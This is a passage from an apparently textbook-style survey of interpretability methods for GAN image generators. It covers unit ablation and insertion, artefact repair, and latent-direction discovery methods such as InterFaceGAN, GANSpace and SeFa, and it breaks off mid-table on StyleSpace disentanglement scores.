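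They applied this to 32 faces from a small generator with 1,987 units, grouped units with similar contributions, and ablated whole groups. Removing a "brown hair" group made the person blond, and removing a "blond hair" group made the person brunette. Removing the teeth group closed an open smile. Removing both the eye and teeth groups closed the mouth and left a dark patch around the eyes.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that hair colour and smiles have natural substitutes, while eyes have none. They also credit adversarial training for the realistic closed smile. That seems doubtful, because the generator was never trained to produce realistic images with units missing. Still, the hair result is a useful warning that setting units to zero doesn't always produce a picture without the concept, since zero may itself lead to some other appearance.

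### Necessary or sufficient

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, if ablating a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary for that behaviour under the conditions tested, though another feature might compensate elsewhere. If adding the feature produces the behaviour, the feature can be sufficient in that context, but adding it may bypass the computation that would normally have activated it.

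Unit 314, the window unit that Bau and colleagues tested in the kitchen generator, predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy. Some large windows appear while it is inactive, so it is not necessary for windows in general. It could still be necessary for the particular windows it is active on, and ablating it in those pictures would test this. The 78.2% accuracy also does not show that the unit is sufficient, because prediction involves no intervention. Showing that would require switching the unit on in kitchens without a window and seeing windows appear.

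### Doors that appear and doors that don't

Bau and colleagues inserted 20 door units at a single cell of layer 4 in church pictures. The inserted values were always the same, but the doors differed in size, direction, material and style to suit the building around them. A door already nearby sometimes grew larger. These units seem to represent "a door here", and the surrounding features determine what the door looks like.

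The effect of activating door units depends heavily on location. In 2020 Bau and colleagues activated them at every cell of the feature maps in 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and almost impossible to add to trees or sky. So the door units are sufficient for a door only in a suitable context. An average over all positions would hide these differences, which is a reason to report the effect of an insertion separately for each kind of background.

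To find out what happens to the door signal in the sky, Bau and colleagues made the same insertion at many cells and measured how much each later layer changed. They divided each unit's change by that unit's usual magnitude, so that units with large values would not dominate, and then averaged over the layer. The small change at layer 4 grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the change was stronger near buildings than near trees and sky.

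This measurement is less informative than it looks because the last layers determine the pixels, so an insertion that produces a visible door must change those layers more than one that doesn't. The tracing shows how the size of the signal changes from layer to layer, but it doesn't identify the units or weights that suppress the signal in the sky. Bau and colleagues list why the insertion fails and how later layers suppress the signal as open questions.

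The later paper *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible mechanism. It treats the weights $W$ of a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of numbers, for example 512 of them, that all incoming units have at one cell. (This $k$ is unrelated to the insertion values above.) The value $v$ is the small patch of features that the layer produces from the key, so $v \approx Wk$. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys. A key therefore describes a context, and the weights determine what the generator draws in that context.

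One can test this by rewriting a single pair. To make a key $k_*$ produce a new value while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the weights have to change in one particular direction:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

The matrix $C$ records how the keys usually vary together, and the vector $\Lambda$ depends on the new value. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues find $\Lambda$ by optimisation. In a StyleGAN2 that makes church pictures, they replaced the pair for tower tops with one for treetops, and trees then grew out of towers in all of its pictures. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) presents this work as a response to the failed door insertions. The edit shows that the weights of one layer can hold a rule about context. It is less clear whether one layer also keeps doors out of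 the sky, because the door signal changes over many layers.

### GANPaint

The same interventions can serve as a drawing tool. In GANPaint, an early GAN image editor that Bau and colleagues built, each button stands for a concept such as "door" or "brick" and controls 20 units. Painting activates those units under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, write both operations as one formula:

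$$r_e = (1-\alpha_c) \odot r + \alpha_c \odot (s\,p_c)$$

The mask $\alpha_c$ is 1 for the concept's units at the painted cells and 0 everywhere else, $p_c$ contains the units' average values for that concept, and $s$ sets the strength. With $s = 0$ the formula removes the object, and with $s > 0$ it adds one. Taking $p_c$ from another picture instead gives the object some of that picture's look. This worked unevenly, and could vary the shape of a dome but not its colour.

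Because the editor works on the 8×8 maps of layer 4, the brush can't select an area smaller than 32×32 pixels. The limits described above also apply, so a user who paints a door in the sky will usually get nothing. When Bau and colleagues tried to erase all the chairs from one picture, distorted pieces that looked like chair legs remained.

### Repairing artefacts

Some units correspond to visual defects, or artefacts, rather than to objects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit of layer 4 most, out of a sample of 1,000, and noted which units had visible artefacts in them. Finding 20 such units among 512 took about ten minutes. They then ablated all 20 and measured the effect with the FID, for which lower is better. This score passes real and generated pictures through an image classifier and compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting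 features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Ablating the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, versus 49.9% when random units were ablated. The random control shows that the improvement comes from the choice of units, not from ablation itself.

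However, the FID comparison used 10,000 generated pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so the figures measure the improvement from repairing bad pictures. The gain on the generator's ordinary output should be smaller, since many ordinary pictures activate these units only weakly.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) selected the pictures differently, labelling the output of three Progressive GANs by hand. They found artefacts in 17% of churches, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms, then tried several repairs on 1,000 flawed pictures from each generator. One repair, an automatic method that Bau and colleagues had proposed, removed the units for which the pictures that activated them most had the worst FID. Another trained a classifier to recognise flawed pictures, used it to mark the flawed region, and removed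 the units with the highest IoU with that region. The last repair weakened such units over several layers instead of setting them to zero in a single layer.

| FID of the flawed pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that match the flaws removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
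| Units that match the flaws weakened over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| For comparison: pictures without flaws | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic method helped with churches and bedrooms but left faces worse than before, and worse than removing random units did. A unit's top pictures can have a bad FID just because they are unusual. In the church generator, for instance, the top pictures for the unit with the fifth-worst score looked natural. Even after the best repair, when people relabelled 500 of the repaired pictures from each generator, they called only about half of them normal.

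Tousi and colleagues also found that several units can contribute to the same kind of artefact. Removing 15 hand-picked units fixed a texture error that remained after removing either of two automatically chosen sets of 20. Removing more and more units is not a solution, because in one picture this shrank a stain in the sky but made the trees and the church worse. Some repairs also removed things that were not defects, such as sunglasses.

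Two other studies looked for artefact units without labels. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, searched for units that are active only in a small region around the current latent code. Suppressing 100 of them raised a realism score for five of seven generators, but lowered it for Progressive GAN's bedrooms and churches. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, zeroed individual feature-map cells that are active for at most 30% of latent codes. Doing this in three early layers of a StyleGAN2 for faces lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6, while random ablation in the same layers raised it to 178.0. But rarely active cells also contribute unusual content that is not defective. When Choi and colleagues raised the limit to 50%, the pictures lost many individual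 features, and at 70% the FID rose to 277.7.

### Swapping groups of units between pictures

Zeroing or forcing units can put a layer into a state that no latent code would produce. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, reduce this problem by taking the new values from another picture. They generate two pictures from latent codes $z_1$ and $z_2$. At one layer, they replace the values of a group of units $U$ in the first picture with those from the second, then run the later layers to produce what they call a hybrid. If $U$ controls hair, the hybrid should show the first person with the second person's hair.

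This leads to a definition of a module. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of all states that a layer can take when the generator runs normally, and $\mathcal{V}_U$ and $\mathcal{V}_{\overline{U}}$ the states that the group and the remaining units can take. The group is modular if

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_U \times \mathcal{V}_{\overline{U}}$$

In words, any state of the group can occur together with any state of the other units. A swap then always gives a picture that the generator could have made without one. The door units of the church generator are probably not a module by this standard, since the values they take for doors don't seem to occur together with sky. Besserve and colleagues prove that swaps always give such pictures if the group and the other units depend on different latent numbers. In Progressive GAN every unit depends on all 512 latent numbers, so the proof doesn't apply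 and one has to test groups by experiment.

The method finds candidate groups without a segmentation network or any labels. It swaps one unit at a time over many pairs of pictures and averages the absolute change at each pixel:

$$\mathrm{IM}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2} \big| Y_U(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1) \big|$$

where $Y_U(z_1, z_2)$ is the hybrid. The resulting influence map shows which part of the picture a unit affects. Besserve and colleagues smooth each map, keep its strongest quarter, and use non-negative matrix factorisation to express all the maps as mixtures of a few common patterns. Each unit then joins the group of the pattern that contributes most to its map.

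On faces from a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator, the units formed three groups, for the background, the face and the hair. When the grouping was repeated on partly different sets of units, over 90% of the units included in both runs got the same group. With four groups, the agreement dropped considerably. A simple GAN also gave three stable groups, but they corresponded less well to concepts, and one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. The maps record positions, which are a good guide to concepts in centred portraits because hair and eyes are always in roughly the same place. The method would probably do worse at separating trees from buildings in church pictures, where either can be almost anywhere.

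In BEGAN, a GAN that makes sharper faces, swapping a group of units in one layer had little visible effect, so Besserve and colleagues had to swap the same group in two successive layers. One group transferred hair, and the other two transferred different aspects of the face. The hybrids' FID relative to real photographs was between 2% and 16% higher than that of ordinary output, so the swaps reduced realism only slightly.

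They also combined object classes in BigGAN, again by swapping two successive layers. Some hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree, and others showed a teddy bear with a koala's colouring. These pictures show that object and background are partly separable inside the generator, but they are not evidence of modules in the strict sense, because BigGAN normally receives one class label per picture and might never produce such a combination by itself.

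## Finding latent directions for pose, age and other properties

When a head turns, the nose, ears, hairline and shadows all move together. Turning a head by setting units would require coordinated changes to many units at many cells. Moving the latent code in the right direction changes them all together. That direction is hard to find because a random vector in a 512-dimensional space usually changes several properties at once.

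### Directions from labelled pictures

If a classifier can recognise a property, one can look for where in latent space that property changes. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called InterFaceGAN. The method assumes that a flat boundary separates, for example, the codes of young faces from those of old ones, and moves a code straight towards or across that boundary.

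1. Train a predictor on labelled photographs. Theirs learned smile, age, gender and eyeglasses from CelebA, a set of annotated celebrity photographs, along with the positions of five facial landmarks.
2. Generate 500,000 pictures from random codes and score each one. (The sample is this large partly because few of the generated faces wear glasses.)
3. For each property, keep the 10,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. This leaves out ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces, where the predictor is often wrong.
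4. Fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds a separating plane, to the latent codes of 70% of these pictures. Test it on the rest.
5. Take the vector $n$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to the plane, and edit a picture by generating $G(z + \alpha n)$.

For a Progressive GAN that makes faces, the planes classified latent codes with the following accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
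|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out extreme cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| The other 480,000 pictures | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The first row makes the results look better than they are because it covers only clear cases. The second row includes pictures that the predictor may have mislabelled. The second row's figure for glasses means little, because so few faces wear them that always answering "no glasses" might do just as well.

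A plane that separates codes shows only a correlation, as IoU does for units. To test whether the directions control the properties, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) moved 2,000 codes along each direction and scored the pictures again in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work. The table gives the average change in each score, with "male" as the positive direction for gender.

| Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile |
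|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gender | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Age | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Glasses | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Smile | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.60 |

Moving along the pose or smile direction changes other attributes fairly little. The glasses direction, however, raises the gender score more than the glasses score. Adding glasses also makes a face look older, but ageing a face rarely adds glasses.

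According to Zhou, methods that use labels give the best edits when labels or classifiers are available. They are probably a good starting point for anyone with a reliable classifier for the property. They also work for properties that are not attributes in the usual sense, such as flaws in the image. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 flawed pictures by hand, fitted a plane to separate the codes of flawed pictures from those of good ones, and repaired some artefacts by moving codes to the good side.

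### Removing an unwanted property by projection

The angles between the directions show the same entanglement. The cosine between two unit vectors is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Shen and colleagues measured 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. The correlations between the scores of the 500,000 pictures were similar, at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. A linear model predicts this agreement, because if each score is proportional to $n \cdot z$ and the codes are Gaussian, the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their directions.

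The training photographs show nearly the same correlations, because the older men in them are more likely to wear glasses. The generator has reproduced this pattern, and the latent directions reflect it. *GANalyzer* (2023) also describes the link between age and glasses as typical of GANs.

To change property 1 without property 2, Shen and colleagues subtract from $n_1$ the part that points along $n_2$:

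$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

In a two-dimensional example with an angle close to the measured one, let the gender direction be $n_2 = (1, 0)$ and the age direction be $n_1 = (0.50, 0.87)$, so that $n_1 \cdot n_2 = 0.50$.

- Moving 2 units along $n_1$ adds (1.00, 1.74) to the code. The age score $n_1 \cdot z$ rises by 2, and the gender score $n_2 \cdot z$ rises by 1.
- The projection gives $n_1' = (0.50, 0.87) - 0.50 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.87)$, which is (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1.
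- Moving 2 units along the new direction adds (0, 2). The gender score stays the same, and the age score rises by 0.87 × 2 = 1.74.

Removing gender therefore reduces the effect on age by 13%. To remove several unwanted properties, one subtracts the projection onto the plane that their directions span. Subtracting them one after another does not work if the directions are not at right angles to each other, because removing age second would put some gender back. The three cosines above imply that a glasses direction keeps 84% of its length after both age and gender are removed, so most of it was already independent of them, at least in the linear model.

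Projection fails in StyleGAN's W space. Shen and colleagues found that the age and glasses directions there are almost at right angles, so the subtraction changes almost nothing, yet faces still gain glasses as they are aged. Under the linear model, the glasses score should not change, so the model must be wrong for these codes. A small cosine in W is therefore weak evidence that two properties are independent, and one has to check the edited images. W is still better than Z for large edits. Making a face much older changed its hair length and face shape in Z but not in W.

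### The largest variations, without labels

A classifier can only lead to properties that somebody thought of in advance. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, instead used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads the most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. They drew a million random codes, mapped them to StyleGAN's W space and ran PCA on the result, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. If the columns of $V$ are the components, an edit is

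$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each number in $x$ works like a slider.

PCA on Z would be useless because a standard Gaussian has the same variance in every direction. BigGAN has no intermediate latent space W, so Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the output of its first linear layer and used regression to find the latent direction corresponding to each component.

In a StyleGAN2 for faces, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance. In every generator tested, large changes to viewpoint and geometry occurred only in about the first 20. The same pattern appeared with cats, where fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 changed the cat's appearance but kept its pose and the camera angle. Fixing eight random directions instead let almost everything change.

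Individual components often mix several properties. The first component for faces controls gender fairly cleanly, but the second combines gender with head rotation. PCA ranks directions by variance, and there is no particular reason for human concepts to match that ranking. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, got better and less entangled edits from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. This is a little surprising, because Härkönen and colleagues had already found the principal coordinates to be nearly independent. Li and colleagues argue that one set of components for the whole space can lead away from the codes a generator normally uses, so they compute separate components for each neighbourhood.

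Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, do without sampling altogether. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first step that acts on the latent code. Write that step as $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ gives

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n,$$

so the edit adds the same vector $\alpha A n$ for every picture. If $An = 0$, nothing changes. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the unit vector that makes this change as large as possible:

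$$\max_n \; \lVert An \rVert^2 = n^T A^T A\, n \quad \text{subject to} \quad n^T n = 1$$

To handle the constraint, introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the gradient of $n^T A^T A n - \lambda(n^T n - 1)$ to zero:

$$2A^T A n - 2\lambda n = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad A^T A n = \lambda n$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$. A unit eigenvector $n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $\lVert An \rVert^2 = \lambda n^T n = \lambda$, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue changes $y$ the most, and the others rank by eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues were 9 and 4, a step of length 1 along the first direction would change $y$ by 3, and the same step along the second would change it by 2. For StyleGAN, $A$ is the matrix that turns $w$ into styles, and one can stack the matrices of several layers. The computation takes less than a second.

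*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on latent vectors. The two methods find nearly the same directions in a generator like Progressive GAN, where a Gaussian code enters once through a linear step, because $y$ spreads most in the direction that $A$ stretches most. They differ more in StyleGAN, where the latent vectors in W already vary more in some directions than others. In their own comparison on StyleGAN faces, Shen and Zhou report that users preferred SeFa's edits in 59% of choices and GANSpace's in 41%.

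A large change in $y$ need not be a meaningful change in the picture, and a meaningful change can be small. SeFa found no separate direction for glasses in Progressive GAN. The best candidate had the same effects as the gender direction, raising the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou's explanation is that glasses are too small a variation to rank highly. Its pose direction, on the other hand, nearly matched InterFaceGAN's, at 0.51 against 0.53. Because it costs so little, SeFa is a sensible first look at any new generator, but it is a poor way to search for a small detail. (How local these edits are is a separate question, which belongs with the factors of feature maps.)

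### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, look for edits that are easy to distinguish from one another. They train a matrix $A$, whose $K$ columns are candidate directions, together with a second network called the reconstructor. The generator itself stays fixed. In each training step they pick a random code $z$, a column $k$ and a distance $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, and generate one picture from $z$ and another from the shifted code. The reconstructor sees both pictures and guesses the column and the distance. Training minimises

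$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + \lambda L_r(\varepsilon, \hat{\varepsilon})\big]$$

where $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ are the guesses, $L_{cl}$ and $L_r$ penalise errors in them, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Both $A$ and the reconstructor change to lower the loss, so directions with similar effects move apart. The second term matters because without it, some directions turned every picture into the same one, which is very easy to recognise. The columns also need a fixed length, or they grow without limit for the same reason.

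Eleven people working in machine learning or computer vision judged the results. They saw each direction's effect on ten codes and counted the direction as interpretable if it acted consistently and changed a single, easily understood factor.

| Share of directions judged interpretable | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | ImageNet (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
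| Random directions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Learned directions | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

On the two generators of realistic pictures, the learned directions barely beat the better of the two baselines, but they were more varied. In BigGAN, all of the interpretable random directions that changed geometry were zooms, and most of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture. The learned set covered all three types and included a direction that removes the background. For anime, the reconstructor identified 99% of the directions correctly but people could interpret only about a quarter of them, which shows that directions can be distinguishable without being meaningful.

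For BigGAN, raising $K$ from 15 to 120 also increased the share of directions that people found interpretable from 30% to 69%, although larger sets often contained duplicates. The method requires at least 100,000 training steps, so it makes most sense when quicker methods have missed something. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose it because it does not force directions to be at right angles.

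### Who names an unlabelled direction

None of these three methods names the directions it finds. In GANSpace and SeFa, a person moves a slider, watches how the images change and labels the direction accordingly. Voynov and Babenko's judges decided whether a direction was clear, which doesn't determine what to call it.

This step is more arbitrary than it looks from the finished sliders. A user of GANSpace chooses a component and a range of layers to apply it to. StyleGAN's 18 layers have 171 possible ranges, so the first 100 components alone offer 17,100 candidate edits, and papers show a selection that somebody liked. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) openly describe a similar selection for a diffusion model in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. They trained 64 sliders for each kind of picture, kept ten whose effects they could recognise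 and found useful, and had software write the labels.

The name also depends on which part of the change a person notices. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that makes a car sportier and also places it on an open road, so "open road" would be an equally accurate label. In BigGAN, a direction that makes pictures bluer might mean winter for one class of object and night for another. Härkönen and colleagues' "wrinkles" direction ages adults but barely changes children's faces, so anyone who named it while looking at children would have chosen a different name or discarded it. A reasonable precaution is to have a second person name the direction from new pictures without seeing the first label, and then to score the named property with a classifier, as InterFaceGAN does.

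### Directions from text, and curved paths

A text prompt settles the name in advance. StyleCLIP, a system from 2021 that Zhou describes, relies on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts that can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. Starting from the code $w_s$ of a picture and a text $t$, such as "a person with curly hair", StyleCLIP searches for

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; D_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(G(w), t) + \lambda_{L2} \lVert w - w_s \rVert_2 + \lambda_{ID} L_{ID}(w, w_s)$$

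The first term measures the mismatch between picture and text, the second keeps the code near its starting point, and the third keeps the person recognisable. The search produces a new code $w^*$ for one picture. The difference $w^* - w_s$ is a direction, but the objective doesn't ensure that it works on other faces. The objective also rewards anything that CLIP associates with the phrase, and Zhou lists disentangled edits as an unsolved problem for this approach. The method is useful to someone who can describe a property but has no classifier for it.

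All of the direction methods so far move in straight lines. If a property follows a curve through latent space, a straight line will leave it sooner or later. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, learn a change of coordinates instead. An invertible network $T$ converts a code $z$ into a list of factors $\tilde{z} = T(z)$, where each factor is a group of numbers that stands for one concept and a leftover factor holds everything else. One changes a factor and converts back:

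$$z^* = T^{-1}(\tilde{z}^*)$$

A straight line in the new coordinates becomes a curve in the old ones. Since $T$ is invertible, the conversion itself loses no information.

To teach $T$ a concept, Esser and colleagues use pairs of pictures that share it, such as two animals of the same species. Training pushes the factor for that concept to be similar in both pictures and the other factors to be unrelated. Where such pairs are hard to find, they can be made using two sketches. For "roundness", one sketch has rounded lines and the other angular ones, and a style-transfer program redraws the training pictures in both styles. The network can also learn independent factors without any pairs, but a person then has to name them.

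Their experiments cover autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct pictures, and classifiers. It is unclear how much a GAN would gain, because its latent codes already follow a simple distribution. The extra flexibility also does not remove correlations in the data. When they edited faces to add more beard, three of the four example faces also changed gender.

### Applying a direction to some of the layers

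In StyleGAN, one can also add a direction at only some layers. Shen and colleagues did this with their directions in W for a generator of 1024-pixel faces. The table shows how much each property's own score rose.

| Layers (grid) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 (4×4) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 (8×8) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
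| 4–5 (16×16) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 (32×32) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 (64×64 and finer) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pose depends mainly on the first two layers, while age depends on several, which makes sense because age affects both face shape and wrinkles. The last ten layers barely affect any of the five properties, though they do affect skin colour and background, which the predictor did not score.

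Scenes show a similar order. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, generated thousands of scenes and applied ready-made classifiers for properties at several levels, from the layout of a room to its objects and its lighting. They fitted a separating plane for each of about a hundred properties. Many such planes are unreliable, so they ranked them by an intervention:

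$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F(G(z_k + n_a)) - F(G(z_k)),\, 0\big)$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's score for property $a$, $n_a$ is the direction and $K$ is the number of test pictures. The formula ignores decreases, so a direction that raised the score by 0.2 in half of the pictures and lowered it by 0.2 in the rest would get 0.1, although its average effect is zero. The plain average is therefore worth computing too. Early layers determined the layout, middle layers the objects, and late layers attributes such as lighting and colour scheme.

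Shen and Zhou found the same order in cars without using labels, with the first layers controlling rotation, the middle ones shape and the last ones colour. But annotators who looked at the top 50 directions of the first two layers in five generators found a clear or meaningful effect in only 9 to 15 of the 50 for each generator. There seem to be few ways to change the basic geometry of a picture, so checking the first 20 or so directions at these layers is probably enough.

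Applying a direction at only some layers can also help isolate one of the properties it changes. Härkönen and colleagues' second component, which combines head rotation with gender, changed mostly rotation when they applied it only at layers 0 to 2. A later component that changed lighting, age and hairstyle changed mostly lighting when they left out the first five layers.

### Turning heads and moving cameras

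Head yaw, the rotation to the left or right, is one of the easiest properties to find. InterFaceGAN computes it from the positions of the five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth), which indicate the angle because the nose shifts towards one side of the face as the head turns. Shen and colleagues reduced the angle to a label, left or right, and fitted a plane as for any other property. Moving along $n$ turned the head gradually, even though there were only two labels.

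Finding latent directions for zoom and sideways shifts does not require a predictor. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) study these camera movements, as well as colour changes. They enlarge or shift a generated picture with an ordinary image program, then train a latent vector to imitate the result. This cannot work for yaw, because enlarging or shifting a flat picture never reveals the hidden side of a face. PCA also finds camera movements. In BigGAN, one of the components Härkönen and colleagues found controlled zoom in every class they tested.

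Moving along the pose direction in Progressive GAN changed the predictor's scores for gender, age, glasses and smile by at most 0.09. However, the predictor doesn't score skin colour, which visibly changed when Shen and colleagues turned heads a long way in StyleGAN's Z space, but was more stable in W. In a generator of dogs, GANSpace's rotation direction often opened the dog's mouth too, perhaps because of how people photograph dogs.

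Identity is harder to judge. Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after each edit, on a scale where 0 means the same person. In W, pose edits scored 0.46, worse than edits to gender (0.40), age (0.28) or smile (0.21). Recognition networks have trouble with turned heads, so part of the 0.46 is probably measurement error. Restricting the pose edit to layers 0 and 1 lowered the score by 15%, to 0.39, but also reduced the change in pose by 18%. By this measure, the restriction was no better than a smaller edit applied to all the layers, although GANSpace's restricted rotation looked cleaner.

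Härkönen and colleagues found that they could rotate heads realistically up to about two standard deviations from the average in either direction, which is roughly the range that random codes cover. Beyond that, pictures become unrealistic. Less prominent components can go much further, and face roundness still worked at 20 standard deviations. Shen and colleagues, using gender as the example, put the limit for their directions at a distance of about 5 from the plane. Past that point, the face no longer looks like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the generator had practically no training there.

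The training pictures also limit what a latent direction can change. Jahanian and colleagues found that generators reproduce biases in their data, such as a tendency to centre objects. They also found that moving through latent space can shift the output somewhat beyond what is typical, and further when the training pictures are more varied. Progressive GAN can turn a head towards profile even though its training set, CelebA-HQ, has few extreme poses. StyleGAN makes better profiles after training on FFHQ, which is more diverse. Härkönen and colleagues found no component that moves a face sideways in a generator trained on FFHQ, where every face is aligned to the same position. A different search method would be unlikely to find one either. Some generators take pose as an input, so no search is needed, but they still have to learn from pictures how an unfamiliar angle looks.

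## Finding style channels that control one part

Adding a direction in W to a single layer of StyleGAN2 changes nearly every style channel in that layer, and most layers have 512. This helps explain why an edit in W meant to change one property can also change another, as when ageing a face adds glasses. Wu and colleagues tried a much smaller edit, which changes only one of the model's 9,088 style channels. They call the space of all style channels S, or StyleSpace.

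### Why one channel can be more specific than a direction

Moving $w$ by $\lambda n$ changes a layer's styles by $\lambda An$, where $A$ is the same matrix as in SeFa, and hardly any entry of $An$ is exactly zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, worked out what this does to the layer's output. For the outgoing map $k$, the change is roughly

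$$\Delta F^{\text{out}}_k \propto \sum_i \Delta s_i \,(w_{ki} \star F_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the incoming feature map $i$, $w_{ki}$ is the filter that connects it to map $k$, and $\star$ is convolution. A direction in W gives this sum hundreds of terms, whose maps may be active on the hair, the mouth and the background. A single style channel leaves only one term, so the picture changes mainly where that one map is active. Later layers can still spread the effect. A property that involves the whole picture, such as head pose, is also unlikely to fit into one term.

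### Scoring the latent spaces

Wu and colleagues compared the latent spaces using three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines them exactly. To compute them, one first trains a predictor to estimate $K$ attributes from a latent code of $L$ numbers. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of the $i$-th number in the code for predicting attribute $j$, scaled so that the importances for each attribute add up to 1.

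- Disentanglement is high if each latent number matters for only one attribute. For number $i$ it is $D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$, where $P_{ij}$ is the share of the number's total importance that goes to attribute $j$. The overall score is an average that gives important numbers more weight.
- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one latent number. For attribute $j$ it is $C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log_L R_{ij}$, and the overall score is the plain average.
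- Informativeness is how accurately the predictor recovers the attributes.

With four attributes, for example, a number that matters equally for two of them and not at all for the other two has a disentanglement of $1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5$.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that more than 5% of the faces had and more than 5% lacked. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. They trained the predictor on half of these faces and tested it on the other half.

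| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
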